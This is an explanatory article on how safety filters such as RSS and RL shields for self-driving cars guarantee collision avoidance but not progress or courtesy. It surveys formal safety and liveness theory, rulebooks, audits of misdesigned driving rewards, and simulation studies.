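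A developer who wants the car to stay away from the edge can change the objective to favor this. The 2016 planner by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can include a penalty that encourages smooth driving alongside its hard constraints. With such a penalty, approaching the queue at 10 m/s could score better than approaching at 14.6 m/s. But the penalty is part of the objective, so it helps only if the developer remembers to include it and chooses a sensible weight.

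## Theory: why a filter can forbid a collision but not require useful driving

A filter can keep an overly aggressive policy within safe limits, but it has no comparable effect on a policy that is too reluctant to drive. If a car waits forever at a junction with a clear exit, it gets no closer to a collision, so the filter has nothing to block. Computer scientists described this asymmetry decades ago, while studying programs that wait forever for their turn. Safety properties require that something bad never happens, while liveness properties require that something good eventually does.

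### "Never hit anyone" and "eventually clear the junction"

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. For a car, a run is the full history of the situations it passes through. "The car never hits anyone" is a safety property, because any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment and nothing later can undo the collision. In symbols, $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

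$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation.

"The car eventually clears the junction" is a liveness property. Every finite history $\alpha$ has at least one continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

A car that has waited for ten minutes may still cross in the eleventh, so the wait does not violate the property. The same is true of any finite wait.

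A safety property, in this technical sense, need not concern danger. "The car never stops inside the junction" is a safety property because once the car has stopped there, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A filter enforcing this rule could keep the car from blocking the junction, but it would do so by keeping the car behind the stop line. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Cross without hitting anyone or stopping in the junction" combines the safety property of never hitting anyone or stopping in the junction with the liveness property of eventually crossing. A car that never leaves the stop line fully satisfies the safety property without ever crossing.

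### What a blocking monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it if its next step would break a security policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. They must decide from the steps taken so far. To enforce "eventually clears the junction", a monitor would have to reject, at some definite step, a run that waits forever. But the car might still have crossed after that step, so the monitor would also reject acceptable runs. If it never rejects anything, the car can wait forever.

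In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, and a seller who stops working complies with the policy. Schneider also points out that ruling out more behaviour never violates a policy that such a monitor can enforce. An engineer can therefore keep tightening a car's collision filter without invalidating its safety proof, even if the car can no longer leave its parking space.

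An action filter can do more than terminate a program, because it can substitute one action for another. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that monitors which suppress some of a program's actions and insert others can enforce some liveness properties as well, although Schneider thought that substitution made no material difference. So the limit applies to filters that only block actions, and a filter with enough freedom to insert them could in principle get a car across a junction. But it would have to insert the driving that the policy failed to propose, and judge when to set off and how assertively to cross. It would then be a second driving policy, with its own objective that could also be wrong. A filter that inserts only braking avoids this difficulty but can't get a waiting car across the junction.

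### When a shielded policy does reach its goal

Some shields take the destination into account. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield for an agent that must avoid certain states and reach certain others with probability one. The agent cannot observe its state directly, so the shield tracks every state that fits the observations so far. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy could still avoid all the hazards and be certain of reaching the goal. A car with such a shield would not turn into a street it might be unable to leave. A shield that only avoids hazards lacks this protection, and Carr and colleagues warn that it may block every action.

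A shield can keep the goal reachable, but the paper states that it "cannot force an agent to visit reach states", since an agent can wait forever in a permitted state while the goal remains within reach. The paper does prove that the agent will reach the goal if its policy is *fair*, meaning that the agent takes every permitted action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. Intuitively, some sequence of permitted actions always leads to the goal, and an agent that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually follow such a sequence.

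The theorem sets no upper limit on how long this takes. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, has a 1% chance of choosing "go" each time, and must choose it three times in a row to commit to crossing. On average, it will need about a million decisions, or 28 hours, which is not useful driving even though the policy is fair and the theorem holds.

Guaranteeing arrival also requires better knowledge of the surroundings. A shield that only avoids hazards remains valid if its model includes events that cannot happen, so its designers can be pessimistic about other drivers. Carr and colleagues' guarantee of reaching a goal requires the model to contain exactly the possible transitions. If the model includes a gap in traffic that cannot occur, it might classify a junction as passable when it is not.

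A trained driving policy may well not be fair. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the natural policy as picking the action with the highest learned estimate of long-term quality. Such a policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, so if it ranks waiting highest, it will wait for as long as the situation lasts. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, note that modern reinforcement learning typically produces policies with some randomness, although a deterministic policy can be optimal in a finite model with a fixed reward. Randomness gives fairness only if every permitted action keeps some chance of being tried. Fairness is also a questionable goal on a public road, because the permitted actions include stopping in the box and cutting in as closely as the filter allows.

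Even an ordinary objective can make waiting the highest-ranked action. Suppose a car needs to turn across oncoming traffic, and its reward gives 10 points for completing the turn and subtracts 4 for hard braking. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success; otherwise an oncoming car appears and the filter brakes hard. An attempt earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 points on average, while waiting earns 0. A policy that maximises this reward never tries to turn, although it would need only five attempts on average to get through. The developer meant the braking penalty to make the ride comfortable, but combined with the filter, it stops the car from ever attempting the turn.

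Anand and colleagues propose a shield that blocks unsafe actions and also makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to a required goal. An adjustable parameter sets the strength of this second effect, and an operator can raise it when the goal becomes urgent, for example when a robot's battery is low. With a low setting, and under a condition on how the states connect, the robot can stay close to the best reward it could have earned without the shield. The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot moving around a grid. The method needs a known map of which states lead to which, and no such map exists for traffic. Even with one, someone would have to decide how much reward to give up for how much progress, which is a decision about the objective.

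### Why standing still satisfies the rules

RSS is structured so that standing still is acceptable. On a single-lane road, each nearby car may impose an upper limit on acceleration, and the filtered car obeys the lowest. If three cars impose limits of +1, −2 and −4 m/s², the filtered car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. These limits can never contradict one another, because braking hard enough satisfies them all. The filter can therefore check each nearby car separately, which keeps the amount of computation low.

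Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain what would happen without this structure. If a rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car in front. To resolve such conflicts, the filter would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. A rule requiring the car to make progress would cause the same trouble, since it would also set a lower limit on acceleration.

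Standing still is also often the fallback, because a proper response typically lasts until the car halts, as Hasuo notes. He describes RSS as a switch between two controllers. A complex one is designed for comfort, progress and fuel efficiency, and a simple one takes over to carry out the proper response when the safe distance is about to run out. If the simple controller restores the distance, the complex one takes over again. The safety proof holds even if this never happens and the car stays where it stopped.

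The filter can therefore cause an obstruction even if the objective is flawless. With the parameters from the earlier examples, a car at a standstill behind a stationary van needs ½ × 2 × 1² + 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 1.5 metres before it may set off. But the proper response promises only that the two vehicles will not touch, so it may leave the car one metre behind the van. If the van has broken down, the single-lane rule forbids the car to move forward for as long as the van is there, even to begin steering around it. (The full theory also treats sideways movement, which this example leaves out.)

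The RSS designers also wanted a useful policy that does not block traffic, but the collision proof does not cover usefulness. Usefulness depends on whether people choose the rules and their parameters well, and no component of the filter checks it while the car is driving.

### Choosing the RSS parameters

In the earlier example, with both cars at 20 m/s, the required gap was 56.5 metres. Now let the response time be 0.5 s and the minimum braking 6 m/s², with everything else unchanged. The required gap becomes

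$$20(0.5) + \tfrac12(2)(0.5)^2 + \frac{21^2}{2(6)} - \frac{20^2}{2(8)} = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 - 25 = 22 \text{ metres}.$$

| Response time | Minimum braking | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |

Both sets of values are defensible, but they allow very different amounts of traffic. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour with the long gap and 2,670 with the short one.

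A car that must keep a gap of 56.5 metres to the car ahead will seem timid in busy traffic. If another driver moves into the middle of that gap, only about 26 metres remain, so the filtered car has to brake until the gap is 56.5 metres again. By then someone else may have moved in. With the looser parameters, 26 metres is enough and the car need not react.

The looser parameters also have a drawback. At 22 metres the car is only 1.1 seconds behind the one in front, and that gap is enough only if it can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road where it manages only 4 m/s², it would need another 18 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues foresee this and suggest different values for rain, ice and snow. They also suggest different values for robots and people, since a robot usually reacts faster and can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

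That distinction matters most when the car changes lanes, because the driver behind it must also keep a safe distance. In a simplified case where all the cars travel at 20 m/s, the filter could require a following distance both ahead of and behind the merging car. With the cautious values on both sides, the merging car needs a space of 56.5 + 5 + 56.5 = 118 metres. With the looser values on both sides it needs 49 metres, but this assumes that the human behind reacts in half a second. If the human needs a full second and brakes at 4 m/s², the merge leaves that driver 34.5 metres short in the worst case. Using the looser values for the self-driving car and the cautious ones for the human gives 83.5 metres.

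Suppose that drivers in the next lane leave spaces of 60 metres. The car can merge only with the setting that is unfair to the driver behind, and with either of the others it waits. Human drivers get through such traffic by signalling, edging over and relying on someone to make room. But a distance formula can't distinguish a driver who makes room willingly from one who does so out of fright.

### Adding a time limit

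One reply is to add the missing requirements to the filter as deadlines. A rule that a car must clear the junction "eventually" would allow it to take a week, so people want something more like "within 30 seconds of reaching the line". This is a safety property, because a car that is still waiting after 31 seconds has permanently broken the rule.

Schneider considered rules of this form, such as a limit on how many seconds a program may wait for a resource, and found that his monitors still could not enforce them. The monitor would have to stop time as the limit approached. If the rule instead counts the program's own steps, the monitor can terminate the program before it takes one too many. This does not help with a car, because stopping the car is what the rule is meant to prevent. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's analysis by separating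 actions that a monitor can control from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passage of time and the behaviour of other drivers.

A filter could remove "wait" from the permitted actions after 29 seconds, before the limit expires. If there is still no gap in the traffic, the collision rule forbids going and the time rule forbids waiting, so no permitted action is left.

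Planning further ahead doesn't remove the conflict. The backward computation of the safe set marks as unsafe every situation from which the surroundings can force a failure. If waiting for more than 30 seconds counts as a failure, other drivers can force one at any junction without traffic lights by leaving no gap. The computation therefore marks the stop line, then the approach to the junction, then any street that leads only there. A car that obeyed the result would avoid the junction. The designer can instead assume that a gap will appear within, say, 20 seconds. But if none does, the filter has to break one of its rules, so someone must decide in advance which one.

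### Writing traffic law in logic

Traffic law is a natural source of further rules, and researchers have translated parts of it into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Two of its operators are $\mathbf{G}$, "at every moment", and $\mathbf{F}$, "at some moment", which may carry a time window. The rule about the junction becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{at the line} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\ \text{clear of the junction}\big).$$

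*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes formal versions of motorway rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, such as those on following distance and overtaking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites similar work from 2020 on interstates and from 2022 on intersections. These formulas define precisely what a car should do, including eventually, and a computer can check recorded drives against them, but a filter that only blocks actions can't enforce the parts that require progress.

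The translation can also go wrong. In Schneider's example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message. Similarly, a rule against obstructing traffic must define obstruction and specify when a driver has a good reason for it. Even a faithfully translated rule can be impossible to follow, because a car sometimes has to cross a line to get around an obstacle. The survey offers ranking as a way to choose the less bad option.

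### Ranking the rules

Censi and colleagues proposed a widely used form of ranking in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification Using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), one rule may outrank another, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. Two rules may also have equal rank, or the rulebook may leave them incomparable, as with harm to property and harm to animals.

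A rulebook handles conflicts that would leave a plain filter with no permitted action. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. A filter with an absolute rule about lanes would have forbidden the swerve, but a rulebook can rank avoiding the rider above staying in the lane. The paper also describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting its passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side. The ranking determines whether that choice was sensible.

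Their benchmark, a standard test for driving systems, formalises 19 rules and ranks them in a rulebook. They report that the rulebook agrees well with a public dataset of people's preferences between trajectories, which is good evidence that ranked rules can capture a fair amount of what people want. But the benchmark applies the rules to finished trajectories, and judging those is easier than choosing an action while other cars are still moving.

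In the same work, Chang and colleagues score a car's distance from other vehicles by either the worst single violation or the sum of all violations. Both are reasonable readings of "keep your distance", but they can rank the same trajectories in opposite orders. Suppose one trajectory comes a metre too close at a single moment, and another comes 0.3 metres too close at ten moments. The second is better by the worst violation (0.3 against 1), but the first is better by the sum (1 against 3).

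Ranking the rules is a harder problem at the junction. One of the 19 rules is that the car should keep its time to collision with other vehicles above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 seconds and every gap in the traffic would bring the time down to 2.8. If this rule strictly outranks progress, the car waits until the traffic thins out, however long that takes. If progress ranks higher, the car may push into much smaller gaps. Giving the two equal rank amounts to adding them up with weights, so the designer must decide how many seconds of delay are worth 0.2 seconds of margin. If the two are incomparable, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should go.

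Designers were supposed to answer this question when they specified the reward function. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) allows a "rule" to encode comfort, efficiency or a user's preference. A rulebook that included all of these would be a driving objective in ranked form. It would have advantages over a single score, since a regulator could read each rule separately and argue about its rank. But its designers could omit a rule, measure one badly or rank one wrongly, and the filter would then enforce their mistake.

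Developers might try to learn the filter from human driving instead of writing it by hand. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach because filters that assume the worst of other drivers are often too conservative. Its filter limits how quickly the safety margin between cars may shrink and divides responsibility for preserving that margin among them. The shares can depend on the situation, so that a car behind, for instance, has a larger share than the car in front. The method estimates these shares from recorded driving, which could make a filtered car less cautious without giving up the safety guarantee, provided that the other drivers meet their shares.

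However, the recordings alone do not determine the shares. A driver who stays 40 metres back may do so out of duty or because they like the space, and the data would be the same either way. Cosner and colleagues therefore call the learning problem "poorly defined" and compare it to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's rewards from their behaviour. To learn the shares, the developer has to make assumptions about what drivers want.

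## Audits and simulations: faults in the objective that break no safety rule

Developers who train a driving policy must specify what they want from a driver, and their published rewards show where they tend to go wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the papers closely. Only one of the ten fully described its problem, including how it discounted later rewards and what ended a drive, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the other nine from their authors.

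The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research prototypes, one of them trained in a racing game. They are good evidence of how researchers wrote driving objectives at the time, but not of what any robotaxi company uses.

### A crash halfway, or a parked car

One of the audit's tests compares a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives without trouble until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. The auditors could score both cases under nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

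Designers can easily make the mistake of rewarding a drive that ends in a crash more than staying parked. Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre of progress on a 10 km trip and subtracts three points for a collision. A car that crashes after 5 km earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a parked car earns none.

The other two rewards put the drives in the right order, but they could still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues looked for the success rate at which driving scores exactly as well as staying parked. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed and every other trip ends in a crash halfway, that point satisfies

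$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where $G$ is the total reward of a drive. Let the parked car score 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −90. Then 0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. By this reward, a car that completes nine trips for every crash is as good as one that never moves, and any safer car is better.

The auditors converted this rate into a distance:

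$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)\times \text{trip length}.$$

If each trip is 10 km long, the nine successful trips cover 90 km and the failed one adds 5 km. Any car that drives more than 95 km per collision is therefore acceptable under this reward.

Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates acceptable under the nine published rewards with estimated rates for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would have been acceptable. The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only collisions reported to police, and the figure for drunk teenagers is the ordinary teenage rate multiplied by 37. But these errors would have to be enormous to close the gap.

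A developer could raise the collision penalty, but the increase would have to be large. If a successful 10 km trip earns 10 points, a crash has to score about −1,000,000 for the reward to require a million kilometres per collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that such rare, enormous penalties make learning very noisy. Knox and colleagues also discuss the objection that an inexperienced policy facing a heavy penalty learns not to drive at all. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

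### Rewarding rules of thumb

The audit also found that the reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in another two, rewarded following rules of thumb about how to drive as well as the results of driving. Some favoured staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other vehicles or steering straight at all times, and one penalised lane changes.

Designers use this practice, known as reward shaping, because much of a trip's value arrives only at the end, which leaves a learning algorithm with little guidance along the way. A rule of thumb supplies some, but it can be wrong in a particular situation. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing-game paper, the developers noticed that their cars missed the best line through the track because the reward kept them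 in the middle.

Some forms of reward shaping leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a reward without discounting can add points when the car moves towards the lane centre and subtract the same number when it moves away. A detour around a cyclist then doesn't change the total, because the car regains on its return the points it lost on the way out. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy.

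Eight sets of authors told the auditors how they chose their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. This catches faults that show up during testing, but a car that keeps to the lane centre may seem to behave well until an ambulance needs to get past.

### Which faults a perfect collision filter would neutralise

The table sorts the faults by whether a perfect collision filter, added to each reward, would prevent the harm. It covers faults that the audit found in published rewards and others that the audit discusses as risks.

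| Fault in the written objective | Does the filter prevent the harm? | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| It scores a crash above staying parked, or tolerates frequent crashes | Largely | The car keeps no more than the minimum distance |
| It rewards keeping to the lane centre | No | The car does not move over for an ambulance |
| It rewards overtaking | No | The car overtakes when there is no need |
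| It omits passenger comfort | No | The car brakes late and hard |
| It gives the same credit for every kilometre of progress | No | The car leaves its passenger halfway |
| It ignores other people's delay | No | The car stops in a junction |

The first fault, a collision penalty that is far too small, matters much less with a filter because the filter blocks the crash. In the example with one point per kilometre, the car can still complete its trip for 10 points or stay parked for none, so it completes the trip. The protection is incomplete because the fault matters again if the filter fails, and the objective still gives the car no reason to leave a safety margin.

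Real filters sometimes fail. *A Rule-Based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated crash that the RSS rules did not cover. Two other cars collided at an intersection, and the impact pushed one of them in front of the automated car, which hit it. RSS could predict the first collision but not the change in momentum from the impact.

The remaining faults, such as those that affect passenger comfort, would persist even with a perfect collision filter. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger whose driver brakes later than the passenger would like, leaving the passenger briefly unsure whether the driver has seen the danger. The car stops in time, so a collision filter would not intervene. If the filter does intervene, its braking may be just as unpleasant.

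Even progress, seemingly the easiest part of the objective, is hard to score. If a reward credits every kilometre equally, a taxi service that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A collision filter permits both, but Knox and colleagues say that for their own commutes they would prefer the service that cancels.

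Many driving rewards do not count delays to other people, and the filter does not correct this omission, as in the earlier example of the blocked junction.

A filter could also make some faults harder to find. If developers tune a reward by watching the car, and the filter prevents every crash they might have seen, they might not notice that the reward scores crashing above parking. The audit's tests avoid this problem because they require only the reward function and a description of two drives, so developers can run them before training begins.

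### How driving rewards changed after the audit

Some of the same faults were still common three years later. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) list nine publications that left comfort out of the reward. Several others rewarded the car for staying in its lane. Many used the same penalty for every collision, so a low-speed scrape was penalized as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner also repeat the audit's warning that a car stuck behind an obstacle may score better by hitting it than by waiting, because the penalties for lack of progress add up.

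According to Abouelazm and colleagues, none of the leading reinforcement-learning approaches at the time used RSS in its reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses a reward that adapts the RSS distances to measure risk near stationary obstacles and between vehicles travelling in the same direction, in opposite directions or across each other's paths. The reward is designed not to discourage necessary long waits, such as waiting for other vehicles to pass at an intersection. A car trained this way has an incentive to keep its distance before any filter intervenes, and less incentive to force its way through.

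A recent reward for joining a platoon, a line of automated cars that travel close together, shows limited progress. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, give the car 100 points for joining in the right place. They subtract 10,000 for a collision and 50 for joining in the wrong place or reaching the end of the road without joining. The reward also covers comfort by penalising abrupt changes in acceleration.

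We can apply the audit's indifference test to these numbers, leaving out discounting and the smaller penalties. Never joining scores −50, so if p is the probability of joining without a crash, the break-even point satisfies −50 = 100p − 10,000(1 − p), and p is about 0.985. Under this reward, a car that crashes in one of every 67 attempts scores the same on average as one that never tries. Even with a crash penalty 100 times the size of the bonus, the break-even crash rate is one that nobody would tolerate in a human driver. The trained cars crashed less often than this, partly because the reward also penalised near misses.

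An objective can still easily leave out delay to other people. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, train automated cars to merge from a slip road. Their basic reward has four terms, for collisions, speed, following distance and late merging. They score the automated cars as a team by adding up those cars' rewards, but leave out human drivers, whom they model as part of the surroundings. If an automated car merges early and makes a human driver slow down, it gains from the merge and is not penalized for the driver's lost time. A separate limit on risk covers vehicles approaching from behind, but it measures how close they are to a collision, not their delay.

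In dense simulated traffic, their method raised the success rate by 66% and cut the crash rate by 56%, each compared with the best rival method on that measure. These are large improvements in what the cars were trained to do, but neither rate accounts for how often human drivers had to brake for merging cars.

### Cars that use other drivers' reactions

Leaving other people out of the objective matters more when a car can predict how they will react. Traditional planners treat other cars as moving obstacles and try to stay out of their way. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting driving as physically safe but defensive and opaque.

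An earlier paper from the same line of work proposed an alternative. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, let the car choose its actions partly for their effect on other drivers. The planner assumes that a human driver also maximises a reward. For each action $u_R$ that the car could take in situation $x$, it predicts the human's best response $u_H^*$, and then picks the action that works out best for the car:

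$$u_R^{*}=\arg\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(x,\,u_R,\,u_H^{*}(x,u_R)\big).$$

Here $R_R$ is the car's own reward. The formula uses the human's reward to predict the human's response, but gives it no separate weight in the car's choice.

In a lane change illustrated by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while a car that models the human's response merges ahead because it predicts that the human will brake. In another case, the car blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. It also produced a courteous one, in which the car backed up slightly at an intersection to encourage a human driver to go first.

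The researchers also ran a user study, and its results suggest that the car could change people's behaviour as planned. The study measured influence, which a car could achieve while annoying everyone. A collision filter would allow the car to merge ahead of a human driver as long as the human could still stop in time. The car could even learn to rely on that, much as a shielded agent in the game Snake kept cutting off its opponent.

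A self-driving car can also influence another driver in a way that driver might welcome. In the simulation in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If that speed seems to be above a cutoff such as 23 m/s (83 km/h), the car slows down next to the widest gap in the inner lane and blocks the driver until they move into it. The driver gets a clearer lane, but whether this counts as help depends on the driver, and a rule about safe distances does not distinguish helpful blocking from selfish blocking.

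### Putting courtesy into the objective

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that the choice of objective matters more as planners get better. A cautious planner that stays out of everyone's way can have a selfish objective without doing much harm, but a planner with the same objective that predicts when people will give way can cut them off.

Their remedy is to add the inconvenience that the car causes to its own costs. With costs instead of rewards, the car minimises

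$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

$C_{\text{self}}$ covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and destination. $C_H$ is the human driver's cost given what the car does, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what that cost would have been in a better alternative. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the difference counts in the car's objective. The objective doesn't reward the car for making the human better off than in the alternative, so the difference only counts when the car makes the human worse off.

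For example, suppose the car's own cost is 10 for merging ahead of a human and 13 for merging behind, and merging ahead also adds 6 to the human's cost. A car that minimizes only its own cost merges ahead. With the courtesy term, the cost of merging ahead becomes 10 + 6λ, so the car merges behind once λ exceeds 0.5. If both merges leave a safe gap, a collision filter permits either, and the choice depends only on λ.

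Sun and colleagues tested the idea in a one-tenth-scale simulation. The car's objective penalized being close to other vehicles, and there was no separate safety filter. When both cars started at 0.85 m/s (about 31 km/h at full size), the selfish car merged into a small gap and the human braked. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the human could keep a constant speed. At a starting speed of 0.9 m/s, the courteous car merged behind the human. In a left turn across a human's path, the selfish car turned at once and forced the human to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the human passed.

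The selfish car's objective included safety in all these cases, but the car still made other people brake. This is evidence that including safety in the objective does not by itself make a car courteous. However, the evidence comes from a few scenarios in which the car had the human's exact cost function.

The courtesy term can be misspecified too, because it measures the human's inconvenience against an alternative that the designer chooses. Suppose a human wants to turn right into the path of an automated car. If the alternative is an empty road, or a car that does everything it can to help, going first inconveniences the human, so the automated car slows down. If the alternative is a car that keeps its speed, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the automated car adds no inconvenience by going first, and it does.

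In another scenario, the automated car has to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction while a human approaches in that lane and a third car waits behind. With a large enough λ, the automated car backs up to block the third car and keep it out of the human's way, because the courtesy term covers only the approaching human. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once needs further work.

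They also looked for courtesy in human driving, using 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway. They learned one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it from 100 of the recordings, then tested both on the other 53. The version with courtesy produced paths closer to those of the human drivers and left longer gaps for the driver behind. The result on the other 53 is more convincing than the fit to the first 100, because an extra term nearly always improves the fit to the recordings used for learning. But it does not settle how large λ should be, because people may want an automated car to be more considerate than the average driver, particularly when it has no passengers.

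A courtesy term can't replace a filter because, as Cosner and colleagues point out, planners that reward courtesy or cooperation do not guarantee safety. The two methods deal with different harms, so a car could use a filter to rule out collisions and a courtesy term to choose among the remaining actions. The available experiments mostly test one method or the other.

### What happens to learned driving under a shield

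The platoon study by Yin and colleagues is one of the few that report how often a shielded car fails to complete its task. It simulates a two-lane motorway, with one lane reserved for platoons and the other shared by human drivers and automated cars. Every half-second, the car trying to join a platoon either changes lane or picks one of five accelerations between −2 and +2 m/s².

In one version, the reward includes a penalty for coming too close to a collision. In another, a shield replaces this penalty. The shield permits a lane change only if the time to collision is at least two seconds for the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if both kept their present speeds.

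The researchers tested the shield with three learning algorithms. DQN and DDQN estimate the value of each action, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. The ranges below cover four traffic levels, all with a crowded platoon lane.

| Algorithm with the shield | Joined correctly | Abandoned | Collided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 91.6–93.7% | 6.1–8.3% | 0.0% |
| DDQN | 95.5–97.1% | 2.8–4.3% | 0.0% |
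| PPO | 94.4–96.9% | 2.8–5.2% | 0.0–0.1% |

Almost all the remaining attempts ended in the wrong position. With the penalty but no shield, PPO succeeded in more than 97.5% of attempts and collided in fewer than 1%. The shield therefore prevented most of the remaining crashes, but the car abandoned nearly three or more attempts for each crash avoided. Most people would accept that trade-off on this road, where a car that gives up stays in its lane. On a slip road, a car that gives up might have to stop where the road ends.

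The study counts crashes and abandoned attempts but does not measure how much the joining car slows anyone else. Its shield allows some merges that force other drivers to brake hard. Suppose a car moves into a lane 20 metres ahead of another that is travelling 10 m/s faster. The time to collision is exactly two seconds, so the shield permits the lane change. If the merging car keeps its speed and the follower reacts at once, the follower must brake at 10² ÷ (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. A human who needs a second to react has only 10 metres left and must brake at 5 m/s², which is harder than the 4 m/s² used as the minimum braking in most of the RSS examples. The shield permits an even closer merge if both cars travel at the same speed, because their time to collision is then infinite.

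Shperberg and colleagues used a shield in six simulated driving tasks, including motorway driving, merging, a left turn and a U-turn. Each task had its own reward, but every reward favoured speed and penalised collisions. Whenever the car crashed in training, an expert wrote a rule to prevent similar crashes, and the shield then blocked any action that broke a rule. Across five training runs, 28 rules were enough to prevent repeated mistakes. The collision rate quickly fell almost to zero, and the shielded policies generally earned more reward than those trained by other methods.

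The expert was also concerned about collisions for which the automated car would not be to blame, so the rules covered braking so sharply that the car behind could not stop. A filter can therefore protect other drivers from some harms that the objective ignores, if those harms end in a crash during training. The method cannot learn a rule from a driver who brakes hard and narrowly avoids a crash. The results cover only reward and collisions, so a policy that constantly held up the traffic behind it could have scored just as well.

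A shield can also cause trouble for other road users even when the objective is not at fault. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields for a simulated car that receives delayed information about another vehicle. With no delay, the shield brakes continuously until the car has left the danger zone. With longer delays, up to three half-second steps, it intervenes earlier and for longer, and it sometimes switches on and off within the same drive. It has to allow for the worst the other driver could have done in the meantime. Someone following this car would see it brake repeatedly for no visible reason, and a better objective would not necessarily prevent this.

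### An experiment that varies the objective and keeps the filter

None of these studies changes only the objective while keeping a safety filter fixed. Sun and colleagues vary the objective but use no filter. Shperberg and colleagues combine a shield with several rewards, but each reward comes with a different road layout, and the shield gains new rules during training. Yin and colleagues come closest. They tested the car with neither the penalty nor the shield, with the penalty alone and with the shield alone, but not with both. Testing both together would show whether a car that has learned to look for larger gaps makes the shield intervene less and abandons fewer attempts.

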